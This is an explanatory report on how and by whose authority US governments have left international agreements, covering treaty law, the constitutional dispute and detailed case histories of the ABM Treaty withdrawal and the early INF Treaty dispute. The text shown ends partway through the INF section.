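# How new US governments have abandoned international agreements, and what this means for an AI accord

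## How a state leaves an agreement, and who decides in the United States

Under international law, an agreement binds a state regardless of who governs it, so the promises of earlier US presidents stay in force when a new one takes office. An incoming government, meaning one that takes office after a change of leader and inherits agreements it did not make, may have campaigned against the terms it now has to honor. It can usually find a way out, as American presidents have done with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Iran nuclear deal, the Paris climate agreement (twice) and the World Health Organization.

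How hard it is to leave an agreement depends on international law, which governs what a state owes its partners, and domestic law, which determines which officials may decide to withdraw. A US withdrawal can take full effect under international law while lawyers at home still dispute whether the president had the power to order it.

### Three forms of commitment

The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018), a legal guide by the research staff of Congress, sorts American promises to other governments into three forms. A *Senate-approved treaty* is binding and requires the consent of two thirds of the senators voting before the United States can join. An *executive agreement* is also binding, but the president concludes it without that vote. A *political commitment* is not binding under international law, though breaking it may still have political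 consequences. Internationally, the word "treaty" covers both binding forms, so the rules for leaving a treaty also apply to executive agreements.

Political commitments are the easiest agreements to leave. A new government can stop complying at any time, even if the text contains a procedure for leaving. Other governments may retaliate, but the new government has not broken international law.

The great majority of binding US agreements are executive agreements. A later president who wants to leave one has to follow the agreement's own exit terms and also needs authority under US law. That authority depends on what gave the original president the power to sign. Some executive agreements rest on the president's own constitutional powers, and lawyers generally accept that a president may also end these alone. Others rest on an earlier treaty or an act of Congress, and the Senate or Congress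 can attach conditions to leaving them.

There is more dispute over who can withdraw the United States from agreements that the president negotiated and Congress then approved, which are mostly on trade. Some scholars hold that Congress must also approve the exit, because the Constitution gives it power over foreign commerce. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, disagreed in a 2018 opinion on the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). According to Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President’s Obligations Related to NAFTA*, the office reasoned that Congress had authorized the president to carry out the agreement and had "imposed no limits on his authority to withdraw."

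Congress has sometimes forced an exit. In 1986 it overrode President Reagan's veto to pass the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which required the secretary of state to end an air services agreement with South Africa. The administration complied.

To leave a Senate-approved treaty, a new president follows the same international steps, but whether the president may do so without Congress has long been disputed and remains unsettled. Whatever form an agreement takes, the president's withdrawal does not repeal a statute that Congress passed to put it into effect. The statute remains in force until Congress changes it, unless Congress wrote it to lapse with the agreement, as it did for several bilateral trade deals.

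### The international rules

The general rules for leaving a treaty come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. The State Department still accepts much of it as customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. Four of its articles matter most for leaving a treaty.

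Under Article 54, a party may leave in the way the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Most modern agreements have a withdrawal clause, which sets out whether, how and when a party may leave. The clause in the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO in 1949, has the usual components. No party could leave during the first twenty years, an unusually long lock-in period. Since then, any party may leave after a one-year notice period, which starts when it gives notice to the depositary, the body that receives and circulates a treaty's formal documents. NATO's depositary is the US government, so if an American president decided to leave, the government would in effect notify itself and then inform the allies.

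Some withdrawal clauses require a party to give a reason for leaving. Arms control treaties often contain a supreme-interests clause, which lets a party leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

Under Article 56, a party may not withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless it can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It must then give at least twelve months' notice.

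Article 60 deals with material breach, which the convention defines as a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one lets the other end or suspend the treaty, wholly or in part. When a treaty has more parties, the others can end it only if they all agree. A state especially affected by the breach can act alone, but only to suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.

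Article 62 allows a state to leave because circumstances have changed, but only if the change is fundamental, the parties did not foresee it, and it radically transforms what they still have to do. The old circumstances must also have been an essential basis of their consent. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. A change of government fits this test poorly, since any state that signs a long-term agreement can foresee that its leaders will be replaced.

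A government that invokes breach or changed circumstances must also notify the other parties of its grounds under Article 65 and, except in urgent cases, give them at least three months to object. A government that uses a withdrawal clause does not have to prove anything comparable, which helps explain why a president who believes the other side has cheated may still prefer to use the clause. Under Article 68, a state may revoke its notice at any time before the notice takes effect.

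Article 67 of the convention lets a head of state, head of government or foreign minister give written notice of withdrawal. When a US president gives notice, other governments need not ask whether Congress agreed. If the notice follows the agreement's withdrawal clause, it ends US membership under international law, and any American who thinks the president lacked authority has to make that case within the United States.

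### From shared decisions to presidents acting alone

Article II of the Constitution lets the president make treaties with the consent of two thirds of the senators present, but it contains no provision for ending them. How the United States ends treaties has changed so much since the founding that both sides of the modern dispute over who can end one can find support in past practice.

The United States first left a treaty in 1798, when it was close to war with France. Congress passed an act declaring four treaties with France no longer binding, and President Adams signed it. Thomas Jefferson took this as evidence that only an act of the legislature could end a treaty. Later commentators have mostly treated the episode as an oddity or as a use of Congress's war powers. For the rest of the nineteenth century, the two branches generally acted together, according to the Congressional Research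 Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). Congress would authorize or instruct the president to give notice of withdrawal, or approve a notice already sent. When Congress passed a resolution in 1846 on ending the Oregon treaty with Britain, Secretary of State James Buchanan told the US envoy in London that "Congress have spoken their will upon the subject" and that the president had a duty to conform.

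Presidents began to act alone in 1899, when the McKinley administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland. But a 1909 State Department memorandum still called joint action with Congress the more "effective and unquestionable" method. Unilateral exits became more common under Franklin Roosevelt and then became the norm. Bradley (2014), in *Treaty Termination and Historical Gloss*, attributes the shift to executive claims and practice that accumulated over a long period while Congress did not act, rather than to any single episode.

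The dispute reached the Supreme Court once. In the late 1970s President Carter was preparing to recognize the People's Republic of China, and Congress suspected that this would end the 1954 defense treaty between the United States and Taiwan. It passed a law that said, as the view of Congress, that the president should consult it first. Carter relied on the treaty's withdrawal clause and announced the end of the treaty without Congress's consent. Senators and representatives led by Senator Barry Goldwater sued.

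The district court sided with Goldwater, holding that the president and Congress generally share the power to end a treaty. It barred the State Department from carrying out the notice until the Senate or Congress approved. The appeals court reversed. It relied heavily on the withdrawal clause, which set no conditions on how the United States should decide to leave, and noted that no treaty had ever stayed in force over a president's opposition.

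Two weeks later, in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the appeals court's judgment and ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. The justices had no majority opinion:

| Justices | Position |
| --- | --- |
| Rehnquist, Burger, Stewart, Stevens | Dismiss: a "political question" for Congress and the president to resolve, unfit for any court |
| Powell | Dismiss: too early, because Congress had not formally opposed the president |
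| Marshall | Dismiss: agreed with the result and gave no reasons |
| Brennan | Uphold Carter, because ending the treaty followed from the president's power to recognize foreign governments |
| Blackmun, White | Hear full argument before deciding anything |

Powell's opinion has become more important than a lone concurrence usually does. He rejected Rehnquist's reasoning with a hypothetical in which a president signs a defense treaty, the Senate rejects it, and the president declares it in force anyway. Rehnquist's approach would keep the courts out of that dispute too, although the Constitution plainly settles it. Powell voted to dismiss only because Congress had not confronted Carter. The Senate had debated a resolution requiring its approval to end defense treaties but had never taken a final vote.

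Brennan's opinion was the only one to reach the constitutional merits, but it gives presidents limited support for leaving other treaties. It rested on the link between the Taiwan treaty and the recognition of Beijing, and a climate or arms control treaty has no such link.

Since 1979, presidents have ended dozens of treaties on their own. Lower courts have dismissed the few lawsuits challenging these exits, including one by private plaintiffs over a treaty with Nicaragua in 1986 and one by House members over the ABM Treaty in 2002. Congress had not forbidden the exit in any of these cases.

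### Congress tries to set limits

The first direct clash came over the Treaty on Open Skies, a 1992 agreement that lets its members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory. In a defense law passed in 2019, Congress required the president to inform it at least 120 days before giving the other parties notice of withdrawal. This would have given Congress four months to object or legislate, while leaving the decision to the president. The Trump administration instead informed Congress and the treaty's depositaries on the same day, May 22, 2020.

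The legal defense followed in September, when the Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) concluded that the waiting period unconstitutionally interfered with the president's "exclusive authority to execute treaties and to conduct diplomacy." The word "exclusive" was new. For a century the executive branch had maintained that a president could leave a treaty without asking Congress, and now it also maintained that Congress could not restrict the president even by passing a law. David Koplow, writing for Arms Control Wonk (2020), stressed how far this differed from earlier exits, in which no act of Congress had conflicted with a president's claim of constitutional power. The withdrawal became final in November 2020. Some members of Congress protested, but Congress as a body took no formal action.

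Congress responded three years later with a law on a different treaty. Senators Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who later became Trump's secretary of state, had been proposing to bar withdrawal from NATO since 2018. The Senate added their amendment to a defense bill by 65 votes to 28, The Dispatch reported. Congress passed the bill in December 2023, and President Biden signed it. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitation on withdrawal from the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, the president "shall not suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw the United States" from the treaty without the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The law also forbids spending federal money on an unauthorized exit and requires the president to notify Congress at least 180 days before withdrawing. It appears to be the first statute to prohibit a president from withdrawing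 from a treaty unilaterally.

The prohibition may soon matter. In April 2026 Trump told reporters he was "absolutely" considering taking the United States out of NATO, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel has not withdrawn its 2020 opinion, and in Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?*, a former lawyer of that office expects it to advise that the president may leave despite the law. A bipartisan bill introduced on September 24 would tighten the rule. It would make the president consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal, and would end any withdrawal action after 30 days unless Congress approved it, according to Raufoglu's *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* (2026).

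### Does the president hold the power alone?

There is a fairly strong case that a president may leave a treaty when Congress has not objected. That claim is easily confused with the stronger one that a president may leave even when Congress has forbidden it.

Supporters of the president's power to end treaties without the Senate start from Article II, which vests "the executive Power" in the president, and from the Supreme Court's description of the president as the nation's "sole organ" in foreign affairs. They argue that treaties work like cabinet appointments, where the president needs the Senate's consent to appoint a secretary but not to dismiss one. They also rely on more than a century of practice, which courts treat as evidence of what the Constitution means. In 2018, the Office of Legal Counsel wrote that "there can no longer be serious doubt" about a president's power to end a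 treaty in accordance with its terms, in a passage quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

Opponents answer that the Constitution makes treaties, like statutes, the supreme law of the land. They argue that since a president cannot repeal a statute alone, ending a treaty should require the same consent as making it, or at least the Senate's. Defenders of the president reply that this clause was meant to place federal law above state law. They add that Congress can pass a statute over a veto, whereas no treaty binds the United States until the president ratifies it.

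Hessel (2016), in a *Yale Law Journal* note, argues from history that Congress should have a role in withdrawing from treaties. In the founding era, withdrawal gave the other side a recognized justification for war, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to decide whether to start a war. Harold Koh's *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018) goes further, arguing that Congress should also take part in withdrawing from executive agreements, and even political commitments, made with its awareness and support. Few scholars go as far as Koh. According to the Congressional Research Service, the prevailing view is that the president may withdraw without Congress if international law permits it and Congress has not expressly prohibited it.

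The practice of presidents withdrawing from agreements on their own grew up because Congress did nothing, so it is weak evidence that Congress lacks the power to stop them. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) quotes Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, two specialists in foreign relations law, who wrote in 2019 that the president's authority would be "much less certain if Congress were to bar such withdrawal". Judges would probably start from a test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952. Under that test, presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized an act, uncertain when Congress has taken no position, and at its "lowest ebb" when Congress has forbidden the act. In that last case, a president wins only by showing that the Constitution gives the power to the president alone.

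A president has won on those terms before. Congress had passed a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their birthplace in their passports, and the State Department refused to comply. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that judges could decide such a conflict, which weakens Rehnquist's position in *Goldwater*. In 2015 it ruled for the president, reasoning that only the president can recognize foreign states and that the nation must speak on this "with one voice." The Office of Legal Counsel argues that this need applies equally to leaving a treaty. But the Court limited its ruling to recognition and declined to endorse exclusive presidential power over diplomacy in general. The Constitution also gives the Senate an explicit part in making treaties, while neither chamber has a comparable part in recognizing states. The stronger claim therefore looks harder to defend on the merits,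 though no court has ruled on it.

Courts may never rule on this question, because a plaintiff must have a concrete, personal injury to sue. Courts have usually found that individual members of Congress lack such an injury when they complain that the president bypassed Congress. A suit authorized by the whole Senate or House would stand a better chance. An early version of the NATO law included a procedure for authorizing such a suit, but negotiators dropped it from the final text. A private plaintiff might do better by pointing to a specific loss, such as a visa reserved for NATO staff or a contract under simplified purchasing rules for NATO countries.

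Even if a judge blocked the notice of withdrawal and kept the United States in the alliance, a court might not be able to make the president defend an ally under Article 5 of the treaty. The Congressional Research Service expects a suit to compel that defense to meet the same obstacles as a suit over withdrawal, and the executive branch could also argue that the Constitution makes the president commander in chief.

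## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2001–2002

George W. Bush took office in January 2001 promising a national missile defense, which the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty forbade. Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had signed the treaty in Moscow, and the next five presidents had kept it in force. Bush withdrew the United States less than seventeen months after taking office, using the treaty's withdrawal clause.

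### What the treaty banned, and why

In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to defend their whole territory against long-range ballistic missiles or lay the groundwork for such a defense. Each could protect two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area per country. The Soviet Union defended Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and dismantled its system within months of deploying it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002).

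The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying missile defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. Neither country could upgrade its air defenses to stop long-range missiles, or supply anti-missile systems to its allies. Both could still test fixed, land-based interceptors at agreed test sites and build defenses against shorter-range missiles.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave their own people exposed to nuclear attack in order to slow the arms race. Each relied on being able to retaliate after an attack. If one built a shield, the other would fear that its missiles could no longer get through and would build more, giving the first a reason to enlarge its shield. They wrote in the treaty's preamble that limiting missile defenses would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms."

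Even an imperfect missile defense could cause this fear, because it might stop the few warheads that survived a surprise attack, even if it could not stop thousands. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig's study of Soviet records, quotes a 1983 US intelligence estimate of Soviet defenses. American analysts thought Moscow would have little confidence in its interceptors against a full American attack but would value them against retaliation weakened by a Soviet first strike.

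### The arguments in 2001

Pressure for a national missile defense had been growing before Bush took office. Kile recounts in *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control* that Congress voted overwhelmingly in 1999 to deploy one against limited attacks as soon as the technology allowed. The Clinton administration had planned to put 100 interceptors in Alaska and seek treaty changes to permit them. As a candidate, Bush had also promised to offer Russia amendments to the treaty.

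Bush set out a more ambitious position on May 1, 2001, in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *President Bush’s Speech on Nuclear Strategy*. He argued that the treaty belonged to a world with one main enemy, and that the most urgent threat now came from a small number of missiles in the hands of hostile states. He asked his audience to imagine that Saddam Hussein had been able to threaten nuclear attack when he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

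Senior officials developed that example into the administration's strongest argument. A hostile government might never launch a suicidal attack on the United States, but it might start a regional war if it believed its missiles would deter the United States from intervening. Even an unproven missile defense would make starting such a war riskier. The treaty limited American defenses against such a government without restraining the government itself.

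Bush also argued that Russia was no longer an enemy and that a treaty based on mutual vulnerability prolonged the old distrust. He offered to cut the American nuclear arsenal, which would make a missile shield look less like preparation for a first strike. He wanted to explore interceptors on ships and aircraft, which the treaty plainly prohibited. These could hit a missile soon after launch, before it released decoys.

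Critics replied that the treaty did not yet prohibit the administration from doing anything useful. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports such treaties, held a press conference on the day Bush gave notice and published the transcript in *ABM Treaty Withdrawal*. Lisbeth Gronlund of the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed there to the administration's own budget. The land-based system begun under Clinton was to receive $3.2 billion the next year, and the treaty allowed the Pentagon to test it fully. Bush had requested between $15 million and $175 million each for a space-based interceptor, a ship-launched interceptor and an orbiting laser, all of them years from a test that would break the treaty.

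John Rhinelander, a legal adviser to the delegation that negotiated the treaty, added that the remaining conflicts were easy to fix. The Pentagon wanted a test site in Alaska, and a one-sentence notice to Russia would have made it legal. For air- and sea-based systems, the two countries could have amended the treaty to suspend the ban on development and testing for ten years. Rhinelander thought that about 80 senators would have supported that amendment if Bush had.

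Other critics disputed the threat. Senators Carl Levin and Joseph Biden noted that the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a long-range missile attack the least likely danger to the country.

The critics had the better argument about testing, since the budget showed that the prohibited tests were still far off. But the administration also wanted interceptors in Alaska that it could use in an emergency from 2004, and notifying Russia of a test range would not have made an operational defense there legal. Bush was right about the threat from hostile states, though early. North Korea tested a long-range ballistic missile in 2017, although Putin had said in December 2001 that neither terrorists nor "rogue states" were ever likely to have such missiles.

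### From the speech to the notice

Bush and Putin met repeatedly between June and November 2001, in Slovenia, Italy, China and the United States. Putin, who refused to withdraw jointly from the treaty, later said Russia had been ready to modify it but that the Americans would discuss only a joint exit. According to Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld largely confirmed Putin's account of the talks, saying the administration had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a basis on which both countries could withdraw together.

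The September 11 attacks made it politically easier at home for Bush to leave the treaty. For the sake of national unity, Democrats in Congress dropped their plans to cut and restrict missile defense. On November 13 Bush announced that the United States would reduce its deployed long-range nuclear warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years, whether or not Russia signed an agreement. Two weeks later the UN General Assembly voted 82 to 5, with 62 abstentions, for a resolution in favor of preserving the treaty.

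Bush gave formal notice on December 13, telling reporters that the treaty "hinders our Government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" (Bush, 2001, *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*). The State Department sent notes to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The Clinton administration had agreed in a 1997 memorandum to treat these countries as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty, although the Senate never approved that arrangement.

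The exit took effect six months later, on June 13, 2002. Bush marked the day with a short written statement.

### What the supreme-interests clause required

Article XV gave the treaty unlimited duration but allowed either party to withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had "jeopardized its supreme interests." A party that withdrew had to give six months' notice and describe those events in the notice.

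The words "if it decides" in Article XV let the withdrawing government judge for itself whether events were extraordinary and whether they endangered its supreme interests. No court or third country reviewed the decision, and the other party had no right to block it. The treaty's joint commission could discuss changes in the strategic situation, but Article XV did not require a government to raise its concerns there before giving notice.

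The State Department met the requirement with a few sentences, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reproduces. It said that since 1972 a number of states and other groups had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction, that some were prepared to use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. It named none of them. These were trends over three decades more than events. The department alluded to something specific only once, when it said that hostile intent had "recently been demonstrated." This was evidently a reference to September 11, when the attackers used airliners rather than missiles.

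The note also described the end of the Soviet Union and the new friendship with Russia. Those points resemble a claim of changed circumstances under the Vienna Convention, but the administration relied only on Article XV, so it did not have to meet the Convention's stricter test. It also did not accuse Russia of violating the treaty.

Biden, who then chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, doubted that the threats met the treaty's standard for withdrawal. He called this a "nice legal argument" but did not expect it to have any practical effect on the president. Putin called the American reasons unconvincing, yet he acknowledged on the day of the notice that the treaty allowed a party to leave in exceptional circumstances.

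American negotiators originally wanted such a clause to restrain Moscow. Rhinelander traced it to the 1963 talks on banning most nuclear tests, when the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, maintained that his country could leave a treaty at any time and for any reason. The Americans persuaded the Soviets to accept a formal procedure, which also helped win votes in the Senate. Similar wording became standard in arms control, including in the INF Treaty. The 1963 version did not require a government to explain its withdrawal.

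The clause therefore gave Russia time and an explanation, but little protection against a determined president. The notice period still had some value, because the United States remained bound until June 2002 and the two governments used those months to negotiate a new treaty. Russia could also plan for the exit, which it could not have done if Bush had simply started building missile defenses.

### Kucinich v. Bush

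Congress had the same six months to object and did very little. The Nation's *Denied Permission to Sue, Feingold Still Pushes ABM Treaty Fight* reported that Senator Russ Feingold, a Democrat, tried and failed to open a Senate debate in early June. In the House, Dennis Kucinich, also a Democrat, offered a resolution on June 6 calling on Bush to seek Congress's approval. The Speaker ruled that the House could not consider it at that time, and members voted 254 to 169 to set aside an appeal against the ruling.

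Kucinich and a group of colleagues, eventually 32 in all, then sued on June 11, two days before the exit. They compared ending a treaty to repealing a statute, which a president cannot do alone.

In *Kucinich v. Bush*, members of Congress challenged the president's withdrawal from the treaty. Judge John Bates dismissed the case on December 30, 2002, without deciding whether the withdrawal was lawful. He held that the members lacked the personal injury needed to sue, because any loss of their constitutional role in ending treaties fell equally on every member of Congress. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim in 1997, when members challenged a law that let the president cancel individual spending items.

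Bates also noted that neither the House nor Congress as a whole had authorized the suit or expressed disapproval of the withdrawal. Congress had other ways to resist. It could refuse to fund missile defenses or prohibit their deployment, and the Senate could reject the president's nominees or other treaties.

He also held, as a separate ground for his ruling, that ending a treaty was a political question, following Rehnquist's opinion in *Goldwater v. Carter*. He added that Russia had known of the American decision for months and might already have acted on it, a practical concern that applies to any late challenge. The Arms Control Association reported that the members decided in January 2003 not to appeal.

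The case showed that a president can withdraw from a treaty if Congress does not intervene in time. Congress had only the notice period in which to stop the withdrawal, because the treaty ended when that period expired.

### Russia's response

Earlier in 2001, Putin and other Russian officials had warned that an American exit could cause more than 30 other security agreements to collapse. Putin responded much more calmly when the US gave notice. In a televised statement, *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (Putin, 2001), he called the decision a mistake but told Russians it did not threaten their security, because their missiles had long been able to penetrate defenses. He also asked for a binding agreement on deep cuts in nuclear weapons, to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads on each side.

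Other governments were also restrained. China asked Washington to consider the opinion of most countries, and American allies said almost nothing critical in public. A European diplomat told Boese the mood among them was "resignation" rather than support.

Putin got his agreement on May 24, 2002, three weeks before the exit took effect. In the Moscow Treaty (formally the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty), each country promised to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. The Bush administration at first saw no need for a formal treaty. Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, and a leading senator said there was one because Russia had insisted, according to The Moscow Times' *Withdrawal Causes Little Fuss*.

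The Moscow Treaty gave Russia a binding text that imposed very few constraints. The United States had already announced the same reductions on its own. The treaty had no inspection system and relied on START, a 1991 arms reduction treaty due to expire in 2009, for verification. Its warhead limit took effect only on December 31, 2012, the day the treaty was to end. Either party could leave on three months' notice without citing an extraordinary event, so the replacement was easier to abandon than the ABM Treaty had been.

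On June 14, 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. The two countries had signed that treaty in 1993 to cut their arsenals further and to ban land-based missiles that carry several warheads. This was the only formal retaliation, and it was largely symbolic, as Boese (2002) explained in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*. START II had never entered into force, and the Moscow Treaty set lower warhead limits.

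The American exit from the ABM Treaty was also only part of the reason START II failed. The US Senate had approved START II in 1996. Russia ratified it in 2000, on the condition that the United States preserve the ABM Treaty and ratify the 1997 agreements connected with it. The United States never ratified those agreements, and each government blamed the other. START II had therefore not taken effect by June 2002, and Russia was not yet bound to carry it out. Russia gave up only the weaker duty not to defeat the purpose of a treaty it had signed before the treaty took effect.

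One part of START II did matter, its ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Nothing replaced that ban, because the Moscow Treaty let each country choose its own mix of weapons. Such missiles let Russia keep a large arsenal cheaply as its Soviet-era weapons wore out. In December 2001, Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment estimated that Russia would have about 1,000 deployed strategic warheads by 2010 under the old limits, about 2,000 if it kept multiple-warhead missiles, and up to 4,000 if relations worsened.

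The highest of those forecasts did not come true. The New START treaty of 2010 capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each, and in February 2018 both declared themselves within that limit. The two countries had made further cuts in the sixteen years after the exit, although the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty had suggested that freedom to build defenses would lead them to expand their arsenals. This was perhaps partly because American defenses stayed small. In June 2002 Russia's defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, dismissed them as "virtual" and saw no need for an immediate response.

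### What the United States built

Two days after the exit, the head of the Missile Defense Agency traveled to Fort Greely, Alaska, for the groundbreaking of six interceptor silos. Rhinelander had predicted that Bush would leave office with no deployed defense, but the first interceptor was in its silo in 2004. The Pentagon fielded the system well before testing had shown it was reliable.

In 2026 the core of the system is still 44 land-based interceptors in Alaska and California, which the Pentagon designed to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. They could not stop a full Russian attack. The United States has also put interceptors on warships and at sites in Romania and Poland, mainly to stop shorter-range missiles.

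In January 2025, President Trump ordered a far larger missile defense system, now called Golden Dome. It is supposed to protect the country against Russian and Chinese missiles as well, partly with interceptors in orbit. The ABM Treaty would have banned even experimental interceptors in orbit.

### Did the exit cause Russia's new weapons?

In his annual address on March 1, 2018, Putin presented new strategic weapons as a response to the American exit from the treaty and the missile defenses that followed (RFE/RL, *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*). They included the Sarmat heavy intercontinental missile, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and Avangard, a glider that separates from its rocket and maneuvers toward its target at more than twenty times the speed of sound.

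Putin's argument is logical, because interceptors work by predicting where a warhead will fall, and that prediction fails for a weapon that steers or approaches by sea. He said Russia had spent years proposing cooperation on missile defense, that Washington had rejected every offer, and that Russia had then developed the weapons it needed. He denied that they were Soviet leftovers but acknowledged that they drew on some Soviet ideas.

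That denial is misleading for Avangard, the weapon with the best-documented history. Podvig found a project called Albatros, an intercontinental missile with a gliding warhead, in the records of a Soviet defense official. The Soviet government added it to its weapons program in 1987 to defeat the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a partly space-based missile shield. Albatros had reached flight tests by 1990. The ABM Treaty was in force throughout, so the possibility of an American shield was enough to start the work.

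According to the Washington think tank CSIS, research on the project stopped around the time the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the manufacturer reportedly restarted it in the mid-1990s, also before the American exit. Putin said in 2018 that the system was first tested in a 2004 exercise, which would have been hard to do if engineers had started from nothing in 2002.

There is better evidence that the exit sped up the weapon's development. Kofman (2020) writes in *Beyond the Hype of Russia's Hypersonic Weapons* that Russia began investing in the glider in earnest again in 2004, after the United States left the treaty. He attributes this to a deep fear in Moscow that American missile defense might one day work, and describes Avangard as a relatively cheap insurance policy. The Soviet records fit this account. Podvig found that officials in the late 1980s had planned countermeasures, including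 gliding warheads, to use if talks on reducing offensive weapons failed or if the United States left the ABM Treaty.

The timing still does not prove that the exit was decisive. Russia's economy was recovering by 2004, and the government could afford projects it had underfunded in the 1990s. Staying in the treaty would not have removed the fear of an American missile shield either, since Congress had already voted to build one. An amended treaty that capped interceptors might have given Russian planners less to guard against, but the Bush administration never tested whether Moscow would accept one.

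The link is weaker still for two of the other weapons, Sarmat and Kinzhal. Sarmat replaces an aging Soviet missile that Russia would have had to replace anyway. Kinzhal, an air-launched missile that Putin also showed, has a range of about 2,000 kilometers, so it is a regional weapon with little bearing on a shield over the United States. The nuclear-powered cruise missile and the drone fit Putin's explanation better, because both would avoid the path that American interceptors cover.

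Putin also had reasons to exaggerate. He spoke less than three weeks before a presidential election, and Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* judged that his main audience was voters at home. The US exit let him present expensive weapons as self-defense. At the end of 2019, Russia declared the first two Avangards operational, mounted on old Soviet-designed missiles, but The Insider reports no known test since December 2018. Kofman thinks the weapon barely changes the nuclear balance, since the United States has no defense that could stop Russia's ordinary missiles.

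The US withdrawal probably helped turn at least one dormant Soviet design into a deployed weapon, and it gave Putin a public justification for several more. The evidence does not show that it caused Russia to develop all of them.

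## The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 2018–2019

Donald Trump took the United States out of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on August 2, 2019. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had signed it in December 1987, and Trump was the fifth president to inherit it. The official reason for leaving was Russian cheating, whereas Bush had left the ABM Treaty without accusing Russia of breaking it. Barack Obama's administration had found the same INF violation and stayed in, so Trump's exit was partly a response to Russia and partly a new government's choice.

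### What the treaty eliminated

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach most of NATO's European members but not the United States. Europeans feared that an American president would not risk American cities to answer an attack confined to Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to put 572 American missiles in five European countries while offering Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. The plan set off some of the largest protests of the Cold War. Nearly three million people across Europe marched in October 1983, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

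The treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all land-based ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whether nuclear or conventional. They could keep missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. By the deadline of June 1, 1991, they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to NATO.

To check compliance, each country let the other's inspectors into its missile bases for the first time. During the first three years, inspectors could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year to listed sites, and each side kept a permanent watch outside one of the other's missile factories. The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired in May 2001. After that, each government relied on its own satellites and other intelligence. If it suspected a violation, it could call a meeting of the joint Special Verification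 Commission.

### The dispute over the 9M729

Russia was dissatisfied with the ban well before anyone accused it of violating it. The treaty bound only the United States and the successor states of the Soviet Union, while China, Iran, Pakistan and others near Russia's borders built the missiles it prohibited. In 2007 Sergei Ivanov, who had played down the US exit from the ABM Treaty when he was Russia's defense minister, told US Defense Secretary Robert Gates that Russia wanted to leave. Later that year the United States and Russia jointly invited other countries at the United Nations to accept the same ban, but none did.

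Russia could have left the treaty with six months' notice. Instead, according to the United States, it secretly developed a banned missile, the 9M729 (NATO's SSC-8). American intelligence saw the first tests in 2008. The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013, and formally and publicly found Russia in violation in July 2014. Some senators suspected that the administration had kept quiet to protect the New START treaty while the Senate was considering it. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, said analysts had needed several years of tests to establish that the missile was meant for use on land.

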